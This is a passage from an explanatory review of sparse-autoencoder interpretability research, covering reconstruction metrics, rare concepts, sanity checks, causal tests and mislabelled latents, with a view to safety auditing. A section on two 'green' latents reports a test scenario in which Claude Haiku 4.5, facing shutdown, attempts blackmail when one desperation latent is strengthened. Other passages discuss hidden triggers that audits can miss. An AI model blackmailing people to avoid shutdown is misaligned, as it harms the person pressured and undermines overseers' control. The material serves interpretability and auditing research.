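The experiments for and against a unique list studied different kinds of models, which could explain much of the disagreement between their results. Leask and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Gemma 2, which predict text and produce a separate activation for every token. Peng and colleagues studied only embedding models. The topics of a whole document may combine more freely than the properties of one token, which would bring embeddings closer to the theory's assumptions. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

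The SAEs also had different limits on sparsity. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, although the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest. Peng and colleagues argue that too few active latents produce mixtures, so this setting might explain the Einstein latent. But when Paulo and Belrose allowed more active latents on Pythia, agreement between random seeds fell, so the change that is supposed to reveal the atoms may also make the list less reproducible.

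A strong test would be to train SAEs on the residual stream of a language model, independently varying the total number of latents and the number active at once, with several random seeds for each combination. If the atomic theory is right, some settings should produce a growing set of latents that recur across seeds and sizes. Broad concepts should keep their own latents, and meta-SAEs should split fewer and fewer of the recurring ones. If agreement across runs kept falling at every setting, and large dictionaries kept producing new combinations, the case for a unique list would be much weaker.

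Agreement between SAEs alone would not be enough, because the same sparsity penalty could push them all towards the same nine coloured shapes. Researchers would also need to test how the network uses the parts. If it uses "blue" as a separate concept, replacing the blue component with red should have the same effect on how later layers process colour, whether the shape is a square, circle or triangle. If the effect differed for each shape, the combinations might be the better units.

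## How much of the network a list leaves out

A canonical list would also have to be complete. To estimate how much a list leaves out, researchers usually replace a network's activations with a version rebuilt from the list, then measure how much changes. Bricken and colleagues introduced their own measurements of this kind as an answer to "the question we're least able to answer".

### Variance explained and loss recovered

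Variance explained measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its rebuilt version and *h̄* the average activation, then

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A list that always gave the average activation would explain 0% of the variance in the network's activations, and one that reproduced every activation exactly would explain 100%. The sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%.

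Loss recovered measures the effect on the network's predictions. Researchers run the network intact, then with the SAE's version of the activations, then with those activations set to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the three losses are 3.0 for the intact network, 3.3 with the SAE and 12.0 with the activations set to zero. The SAE recovers 8.7 of a possible 9.0, or 97%, although it raises the network's loss by 10%. The score is high mainly because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much. If that had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same SAE would have scored 70%.

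Scores from different places in a network are hard to compare. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss with their main dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% with one of 131,072. They replaced the output of MLP neurons, which the rest of the network can partly do without. Removing the residual stream is disastrous because it carries everything the network has computed so far, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score by comparison.

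Variance explained has a different weakness. It gives more weight to large components of an activation, whatever they do. If 99% of the variance came from a text's topic and 1% from whether the model intended to lie, a list that left out the intention could still score 99%. Some of the variance also seems to have little effect on behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction for their combined output. The result matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but left substantially more variance unexplained. Adding more terms improved the match to the activations but did not improve the predictions.

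Neither score shows which concepts are missing. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and the same number of active latents but preserve different information. For example, one reconstruction might halve the first number in every activation, and the other might halve the second. If both numbers vary equally, the reconstructions have identical scores, but a monitor that reads the first number would work properly only with the reconstruction that halves the second.

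Even a perfect reconstruction score does not guarantee that a concept is on the list. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers a concept whose activations all lie along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild them exactly from two latents that point 80 degrees to either side of that direction, because their sideways parts cancel. Neither latent represents the concept, and removing one causes about eight times as much squared error as removing both. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild each activation with a single latent and reveal nothing about the network's structure.

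### The cost in training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a more meaningful unit, the amount of compute needed to train a model with the same loss. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 11%, a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 would be equivalent to losing about 85% of the compute.

"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" (2024) describes inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The compute figure gives a much better idea of how much of what GPT-4 had learned was lost.

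In the most recent result measured by training compute, from October 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposed model performed as well as a model trained with 12–27% of the original's compute when it used only the parameter components each token needed. This result doesn't show that little has changed since 2024, because Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one point in a very large model, while Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the layers of a tiny one. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that comparing models in this way assumes that their developers used training compute about equally efficiently.

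### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, which they call "dark matter". They asked how much of it a linear rule could predict from the original activation.

Whether a linear rule can predict an SAE's error helps to distinguish possible causes. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "blue" but none for "square". It will leave out the "square" part of every activation, and a linear rule can predict this error from how far the activation extends along the missing direction. But if the SAE overestimates "blue" in some contexts and sets it to zero in others, no single linear rule will fit the errors.

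Engels and colleagues fitted their rules on 150,000 activations from open models and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the rules predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the errors, typically about half. They predicted the size of the error even better, usually explaining 70–95% of its variation. Larger SAEs also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

With the number of active latents fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linearly predictable part of the error in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, but the rest stayed roughly constant. Allowing more active latents reduced this remaining error, and larger dictionaries also reduced it somewhat in some other layers.

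Gao and colleagues had found a similar floor in GPT-4, where a formula with a constant term best fitted their SAEs' errors. With 128 active latents, the formula implies that about 18% of the variance would remain unexplained however many latents the dictionary had. This extrapolates from the sizes they tested, and the floor falls slightly as more latents are active.

To explain the pattern, Engels and colleagues suggest that an activation contains a dense part as well as a sparse sum of concepts:

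*h* = α₁*d*₁ + α₂*d*₂ + … + dense part

The SAE's error would then combine concepts it has not learned, the dense part, and its mistakes in estimating directions and strengths. They think the linearly predictable error consists mostly of missing concepts and the dense part, and that the rest is mostly mistakes. To check this, they built artificial activations from known latents and added noise in two places. Their estimates of the dense part and of the mistakes correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively.

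The researchers also trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The one trained on the unpredictable error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the unpredictable error contains fewer undiscovered concepts. It is not harmless, though, because both kinds of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

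Some of the gap comes from the encoder, since a slower search for the strengths can give a more accurate reconstruction with the same directions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such a search cut the reconstruction error by 15–25% on small SAEs. When Engels and colleagues tried a similar search on Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and barely changed the unpredictable error. If that error does consist of the SAE's mistakes, a weak encoder is probably not their main cause.

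### Why rare concepts need large dictionaries

The missing concepts are mostly rare ones. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London and dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They gave the model each concept's name, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had a person judge whether an automatic description of any of them identified the concept. This method could miss active latents outside the top five, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

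As with the elements and cities discussed earlier, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if it appeared about once in *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of latents that are ever active. This held for all three SAEs. In the largest, *N* was about 12 million, so a concept needed to appear about once in 12 million tokens to have that chance.

Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore take a dictionary about 83 times as large. It would also take about 83 times as much training data if each latent must be trained on a fixed number of examples of its concept. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so the total would be nearly 7,000 times higher.

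Public dictionaries are even smaller. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest residual-stream dictionaries have about 1 million latents, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. If the relation found in Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for them, a concept needs to appear about once per million tokens to have a 50% chance of getting its own latent.

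A list can also cover most of what appears in ordinary text while omitting nearly every concept. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the relation reflects Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about *n* times rarer than the most common one. If a network had a billion concepts that followed this law, a list of the 12 million most common would include only 1.2% of them but account for about 79% of all the times a concept appeared. Bricken and colleagues expected a long tail of this kind, which is why they warned that recovering most of the loss could be misleading.

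Nobody knows how many rare concepts a full list would contain. Chris Olah points out in *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?* (2024) that Claude knows about small coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco, while the largest dictionary had latents for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the full list would be at least a hundred times longer. Olah uses "dark matter" specifically for these rare concepts, and thinks researchers may never find those below some frequency without much more efficient methods. The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own entry, but a network could represent a shop by combining more general concepts, and the list might then be much shorter.

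It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on how common a concept is in the SAE's training data or in Claude's. Templeton and colleagues could not tell, because they trained their SAEs on text similar to Claude's training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that the SAE's data matters. SAEs trained on general text usually lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had one. An auditor worried about biological weapons could therefore train an SAE on more text about biology to find related concepts, without building an enormous dictionary. This would not help with concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

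### Three reasons for a gap

The simplest reason for a gap is that some entries are still missing. In that case, the method works but needs more latents, more data or more suitable text. Researchers should then find recognisable new concepts as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found latents for earthquakes in their two larger SAEs but not in the smallest. Stitching latents from a large dictionary into a small one also reveals this kind of missing information.

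A gap can also arise because the network's content has the wrong form for the method. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time. With ten latents spaced evenly around the circle, the SAE would leave about 3.2% of the variance unexplained. With twenty, it would leave about 0.8%, but only because the same circle had been cut into smaller pieces. A method that allowed a whole circle as one entry could explain all the variance with that entry. Better reconstruction from a larger dictionary is therefore not enough to show that the missing items were separate concepts.

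Finally, some of the computation may be spread across too many small contributions for a short list to capture. Suppose a prediction depends on 1,000 contributions of equal size. An SAE that allows 100 active latents could capture only a tenth of the total, even if every contribution had its own latent with a clear meaning. Weak neuron activations could add up in this way, even if each is negligible by itself. Adding more latents would not help unless more could be active at once, and the explanations would then be too long for anyone to read.

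Engels and colleagues found that part of the error persisted as dictionaries grew, so missing entries are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Their evidence doesn't show how much of the rest is diffuse and how much comes from entries having the wrong form. The dense part they describe could be random noise or a structure that does not fit in a few straight dimensions. Allowing more active latents would reduce the error in either case, so it would be more informative to compare SAEs with methods that allow curves or blocks, at the same number of active dimensions. If those methods explained much more, the problem would be the form of the entries.

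### What a safety auditor could conclude

An incomplete list can still provide good evidence that something is present. If a latent for hidden flaws in code is active while a model writes a program, and switching it off removes a flaw, the auditor has evidence that the latent contributed to the flaw, even if millions of other latents are missing from the list. The auditor can also replace the model's activations at the layer under study with the SAE's reconstruction of them. If the model still behaves badly, what the SAE captured at that layer is enough to produce the behaviour. If the bad behaviour stops, the SAE may have left out its cause, or the inexact reconstruction may have disrupted the behaviour in some other way.

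Researchers often include the missing part in their diagrams of a computation as an "error node", which is the difference between the real activation and the rebuilt one. This lets the model run exactly as before and shows how much a particular output depends on the unexplained part. Sharkey and colleagues consider this inadequate, because the error node contains "everything else" and nobody can interpret it. It is still useful as a warning, because if a dangerous action depends mostly on the error node, the auditor knows that the named latents do not explain it.

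The auditor could not conclude that something is absent from the network because it is missing from the list. Suppose a hidden trigger appears once in ten million tokens, and omitting it from the list raises the model's loss on that token by 5. The average loss would rise by only 0.0000005, far too little to notice in any overall score. A list that recovered 99.9% of the loss or explained 99.9% of the variance could easily omit the trigger.

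Templeton and colleagues found that latents often respond both to discussions of a concept and to particular examples of it. A general latent for backdoors in code might therefore be active on a kind of backdoor missing from the list. The researchers see this as a reason for optimism about unfamiliar situations, but they call the observations very preliminary. Absorption could also leave a general latent inactive on exactly the example that matters.

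An auditor could make a narrower claim that a concept is absent by first planting concepts and checking how many the method finds. For example, developers could train copies of a model with hidden triggers of different frequencies and ask auditors who don't know the triggers to find them. If the auditors found 95% of the triggers above some frequency, an unsuccessful search of the real model would be evidence against a similar trigger. It would be little evidence against rarer triggers, or against a goal that the network represents in a different form.

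## Which tests tell a real concept from an artefact of the method

An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and accept a listed concept that the network never learned. People easily find patterns, and the language models that label latents easily produce labels that describe one. To guard against this, researchers run their methods on material where there should be nothing to find. They also check whether the network uses a part as its label suggests.

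### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave the language model BERT sentences from four collections and looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card. Someone who used only one collection could have given the unit a clear label and would have had no reason to doubt it.

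The researchers then rated sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both raters found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a unit and 82% of the sets that extended furthest along a random direction, but in only 14% of the sets picked at random. On average, a unit showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the shape of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction represents nothing in the network. Some directions are meaningful, but only within one collection. Raters can also see patterns that are not there.

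The result shows that a pattern in the strongest examples is weak evidence for a label, and that researchers should test the label on several kinds of text. It does not refute the recent claims about MLP neurons, which Tigges and colleagues compared with random directions. These units are single numbers in BERT's final output, which resemble numbers in the residual stream more than MLP neurons, so there was little reason to expect them to be special.

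### Latents from networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights in place of some or all of the learned ones. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and compared each trained model with several random versions. One version replaced every weight with a random number but kept the original average and spread of each weight matrix. Another kept the trained tables that convert between tokens and activations and randomised everything else. A third was the model before training.

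They also needed a control in which labelling should fail, so they took the trained model and gave each token a new list of random numbers every time it appeared. The network would then receive a different input each time the word "bridge" appeared, and no latent could respond consistently to the word.

A language model wrote a description for each of 100 latents per SAE. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well in many settings. The gap in description scores was wider in smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

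Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text is already sparse, since any passage involves few of the possible words and topics, and a random network preserves this structure. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the sparse list *z* is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. The other explanation is that random networks produce outputs that look sparser than their inputs. When the researchers passed artificial data and word embeddings through a small random network, SAEs could often describe the outputs with fewer active latents than the inputs. They found some support for both explanations and did not determine which matters more.

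Another measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random models, because most of their latents responded to one or a few tokens.

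A latent in a random network can therefore have an accurate label, such as "the word 'bridge'", because the information was already in the input. An accurate label alone doesn't show that training put a concept there. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge latent is much harder to explain this way, since it responds to text about the bridge in several scripts and to photographs of it. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores are not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

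### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once.

When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all for the most common concepts. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 directions out of 3,200 and still explained about two-thirds of the variance. The TopK result shows that the true directions could be recovered, at least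 in the simpler case where concepts were equally common. The other designs had found different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well.

With a real language model, nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built three handicapped SAEs and compared them with ordinary ones:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder still learns when to use each latent.
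- In the frozen encoder, every latent keeps a random detector. Training can change only the threshold at which the latent becomes active and the direction it writes.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

In the main comparison, the best handicapped SAE scored about as well as a fully trained one: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing (which checks whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession or a language), and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. If these standard tests measured whether an SAE had learned the right concepts, the fully trained SAE should have scored far higher.

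However, no single handicapped version achieved all of these scores. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using the better of two ways to choose the random numbers.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

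The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on editing. Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the SAE on editing, and its directions are far from entirely random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

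The editing test also has a high baseline. It copies selected latent values from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris, then checks whether the model now puts Paris in Japan and whether other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same. The score is the average of the two checks, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore poor. On layer 19, the fully trained SAE and all the handicapped ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their scores there are almost no guide to their quality.

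A simpler explanation for the probing result is that some latents match concepts by chance. The SAEs had 73,728 latents, and the test picks whichever one best matches each concept.

Fully trained SAEs still did significantly better than the handicapped ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs". The results undermine the argument that an SAE must have found real concepts because it scores well, but they do not show that trained latents are meaningless, and every handicapped SAE had learned something from a trained model's activations.

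### Scores that fall as an SAE learns

Noise makes small differences between SAEs even harder to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Chanin ran the same test on the same SAE with different random seeds to estimate how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For the version of single-latent probing that Korznikov and colleagues used, the threshold was 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, so the test may be too imprecise to separate those SAEs, although averaging several runs would help.

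Two other tests can give an untrained SAE a higher score than a trained one. One measures whether removing latents associated with an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, corrects a biased profession classifier. The other measures whether removing latents for one category damages a probe for that category more than probes for related ones. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAE trained.

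The most reliable test was the broader probing comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, which uses 113 datasets, compared with 5 in the older version. Even this test distinguished poorly between SAEs of similar design. Chanin also checked some of the tests on artificial data with known concepts, but could not do this for automatic descriptions, which need real text, or for the editing test, which needs a real language model. It is therefore unclear how well either score tracks the recovery of true concepts.

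### Removing, strengthening and swapping a part

All these scores measure a method as a whole. To find out whether a network uses a particular part, researchers have to change that part and see what happens.

Suppose a small network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher thinks that it first calculates *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. The middle layer has two activations, *p* and *q*:

*p* = (*a* + *b*) + 2*c* and *q* = 2(*a* + *b*) − *c*

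The output is 0.6*p* + 0.2*q*, which always equals *a* + *b* + *c*. Neither activation holds *a* + *b* by itself, but the direction (1, 2) does, and the direction for *c* is at right angles to it. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, *a* + *b* is 3 and the output is 6. The researcher can now change the activations in several ways, in some cases copying values from a run on 4, 5 and 7:

| Change | *p* | *q* | Output |
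|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Ablation: set the amount of *a* + *b* to 0 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Steering: raise *a* + *b* by 5 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Swap: copy *a* + *b* from the other run | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Copy only *p* from the other run | 23 | 3 | 14.4 |
| Copy only *q* from the other run | 9 | 11 | 7.6 |

Ablation shows that the part contributes to the output, and steering shows that it can raise it. Swapping tests a more specific claim. If the direction holds *a* + *b*, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it held only *a*, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network ignored it, 6 as before. Copying either activation alone gives an output that matches none of these.

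The swap is an example of causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable affects the algorithm's answer in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In a large network, the researcher doesn't know in advance which direction matches a variable, so a method called distributed alignment search trains a rotation of the activations to find one.

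Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal to explain what researchers can conclude from such interventions. If changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses requests, those activations influence refusal on the prompts tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak. To claim that a change would have prevented a particular failure, the researcher needs evidence about the prompt that led to it.

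### Why a causal test needs an assumption about form

A swap is good evidence only if the map between the network and the algorithm is simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs it.

In the example, someone might claim that the network first calculates *b* + *c* and then adds *a*. This algorithm gives the same answers, so only a swap could show that it is wrong. No map could find *b* + *c* in the layer above, because that layer does not keep *b* separate from *a*. But if a layer kept enough information to identify every input, an unrestricted map could identify the swapped inputs from the activations, calculate the answer that the false algorithm predicts, and set the activations so that the network produces it. The network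 would then pass the test because of calculations done by the map.

The theorem needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must give different inputs different activations, and for every output, each layer must have some activation that can produce it. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network in the right order, and the network must perform the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are roughly realistic for language models.

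The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that cannot perform the task. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then picks the name that is not repeated. With a flexible map, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights. With linear maps, accuracy approached 100% only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

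The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, although they did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. Testing on new cases therefore helps catch a map that has memorised its examples, but only if those cases differ enough from the training examples.

The obvious solution is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search normally does. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the concept is represented linearly. Their intuition is that linear maps are more faithful because they track training better, but they cannot justify this formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

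*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. This is limited support for linear maps, because most researchers have searched with linear maps. A curved representation, such as the circle of weekdays, can pass a linear test if the researcher swaps the whole plane that contains it, but swapping along a single line would lose part of the concept.

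### Two latents for "green"

Latents already satisfy this restriction on form, since each one writes along a fixed direction. But a label based on the texts that activate a latent can still misdescribe what the latent does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example in which they asked a model for the colour of grass. Two latents in the middle layers were active on the same token. Both responded to the word "green" in other texts and seemed to make words for green more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

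The researchers found the difference by looking at the later latents that each one influenced. The latent that changed the answer was connected to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to latents for the hexadecimal colour codes that web designers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Both latents represent green in some sense, but the model uses one to name the colour and the other to write its code.

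To see whether connections predict which latents will steer a model, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score was 0 if it ranked the right latent first and 1 if it ranked it last, so guessing would average 0.5.

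| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later latents it influences | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it was given only the texts that most interpretability tools show. Connections to later latents helped more than the list of promoted tokens, but the best score was far from 0. Ten groups is also a small sample.

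The distinction can matter in a safety audit. In one test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 discovers that someone plans to shut it down, and it has an opportunity to blackmail that person. It normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. The researchers found several latents related to desperation. Only one was connected to latents about experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others were connected to latents about discussing it. Strengthening that one latent made the model attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. An auditor who monitored one of the others because of its label would have missed the latent that could make the model attempt blackmail.

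### Latents that do a job

A latent can also have a real function without changing the output in the same way each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish "value-like" latents, which carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city belongs to, from "pointer-like" latents, which help with an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

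Researchers looked for pointer-like latents in Gemma 2 2B using tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. In one task, a prompt might establish that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", then include "produce" and "smell" in a list of otherwise unrelated words. The correct answer would be "find". The researchers selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples, across prompts with different words and answers.

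In a TopK SAE, this procedure found nine latents, and removing all nine cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When nine other latents that activated about as often and as strongly were removed as a control, accuracy averaged 93.6%. The damage therefore wasn't just the result of removing any nine similarly active latents, although the comparison doesn't show that each of the nine was necessary. The effect also depends on the SAE and the task. With a ReLU SAE, removing five latents selected for a copying task reduced accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

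The team then removed one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded how the scores for possible next tokens changed. Only a few latents changed the scores in the same direction each time. Value-like latents more often changed them in a limited set of directions, usually several. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered.

If a latent helps with copying, removing it should make "apple" less likely when the prompt calls for "apple", and "ring" less likely when the prompt calls for "ring". The latent has the same role in both cases, even though it affects different words. A test that accepted a latent only if it always promoted the same words would wrongly reject this one. Researchers may therefore need to state what a part is supposed to do before they can choose a fair test of it.

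### The coffee latent that responds to coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to replicate the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic findings. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was stronger the more closely the text related to coffee. When they strengthened this latent, the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to "coffee". They also found latents for more abstract concepts that behaved as labelled, including one for regret and sadness.

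Other labels were wrong. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the". When they suppressed the latent, the model continued with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The effect of suppressing the latent therefore matched what activated it, so the latent behaved consistently and only the label was wrong. A latent labelled "Morocco" similarly responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel".

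Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between latents. Three latents in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they responded to different words and had different effects when strengthened. Five latents in layer 18 had slightly different labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, but the latents did not respond most strongly to the terms chosen for their own labels. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not respond to the word "coffee" by itself but did respond to "cup of poison".

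The effect of steering also depended on its strength and on the layer. The model normally completed "My favorite sport is" with "baseball". Strengthening a tennis latent by a factor of 1 changed the answer to "soccer", and the model began to discuss tennis only at a factor of 2. Steering tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and often had little effect in late ones. Someone who tried only one strength or one layer could draw the wrong conclusion about a latent.

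The replication is a collection of examples, so it cannot show how common these failures are. The SAEs were also about a thousand times smaller than the largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and another model wrote the labels. A better labelling process, such as one that tests each label on near misses, might have caught the mistake with the coffins. But an auditor who works from a list of labels would face the same problem, and the examples were easy to find.

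### What each test can show

Few of these tests check whether a part can make errors. The best example of one that does is still the line-breaking study, in which researchers used their account of the mechanism to design a text that caused the mechanism to make an error.

| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest examples share a pattern | The part groups some similar texts | Whether a random direction would do the same, and whether the pattern holds in other texts |
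| A label predicts activations on several kinds of text, including near misses | When the part is active | Whether the network learned the concept or merely received it in the input, and whether it uses it |
| The method scores much higher on a trained network than on a random one | Training affected what the method found | Whether any particular label is right |
| A fully trained SAE scores much higher than partly random ones | What the SAE learned improves the score | Whether its latents are the parts the network uses |
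| The method recovers known concepts from artificial data | The method works when its assumptions hold | Whether they hold for real activations |
| Ablation does more damage than removing similar parts | The part, or group of parts, contributes to the behaviour on the inputs tested | What it contributes, and whether other parts do the same job |
| Steering changes the output as the label suggests | The part can influence that output | Whether it does so at normal strengths and in other contexts |
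| Swaps through a linear map give the answers an algorithm predicts, including on unfamiliar inputs | The part acts like that variable of the algorithm, if the concept is represented linearly | Whether another algorithm would fit as well, and whether the map did some of the work |
| An input designed to fool the part makes the network err as predicted | The part can misrepresent its input, and the network acts on the mistake | Whether the account covers everything else the part does |
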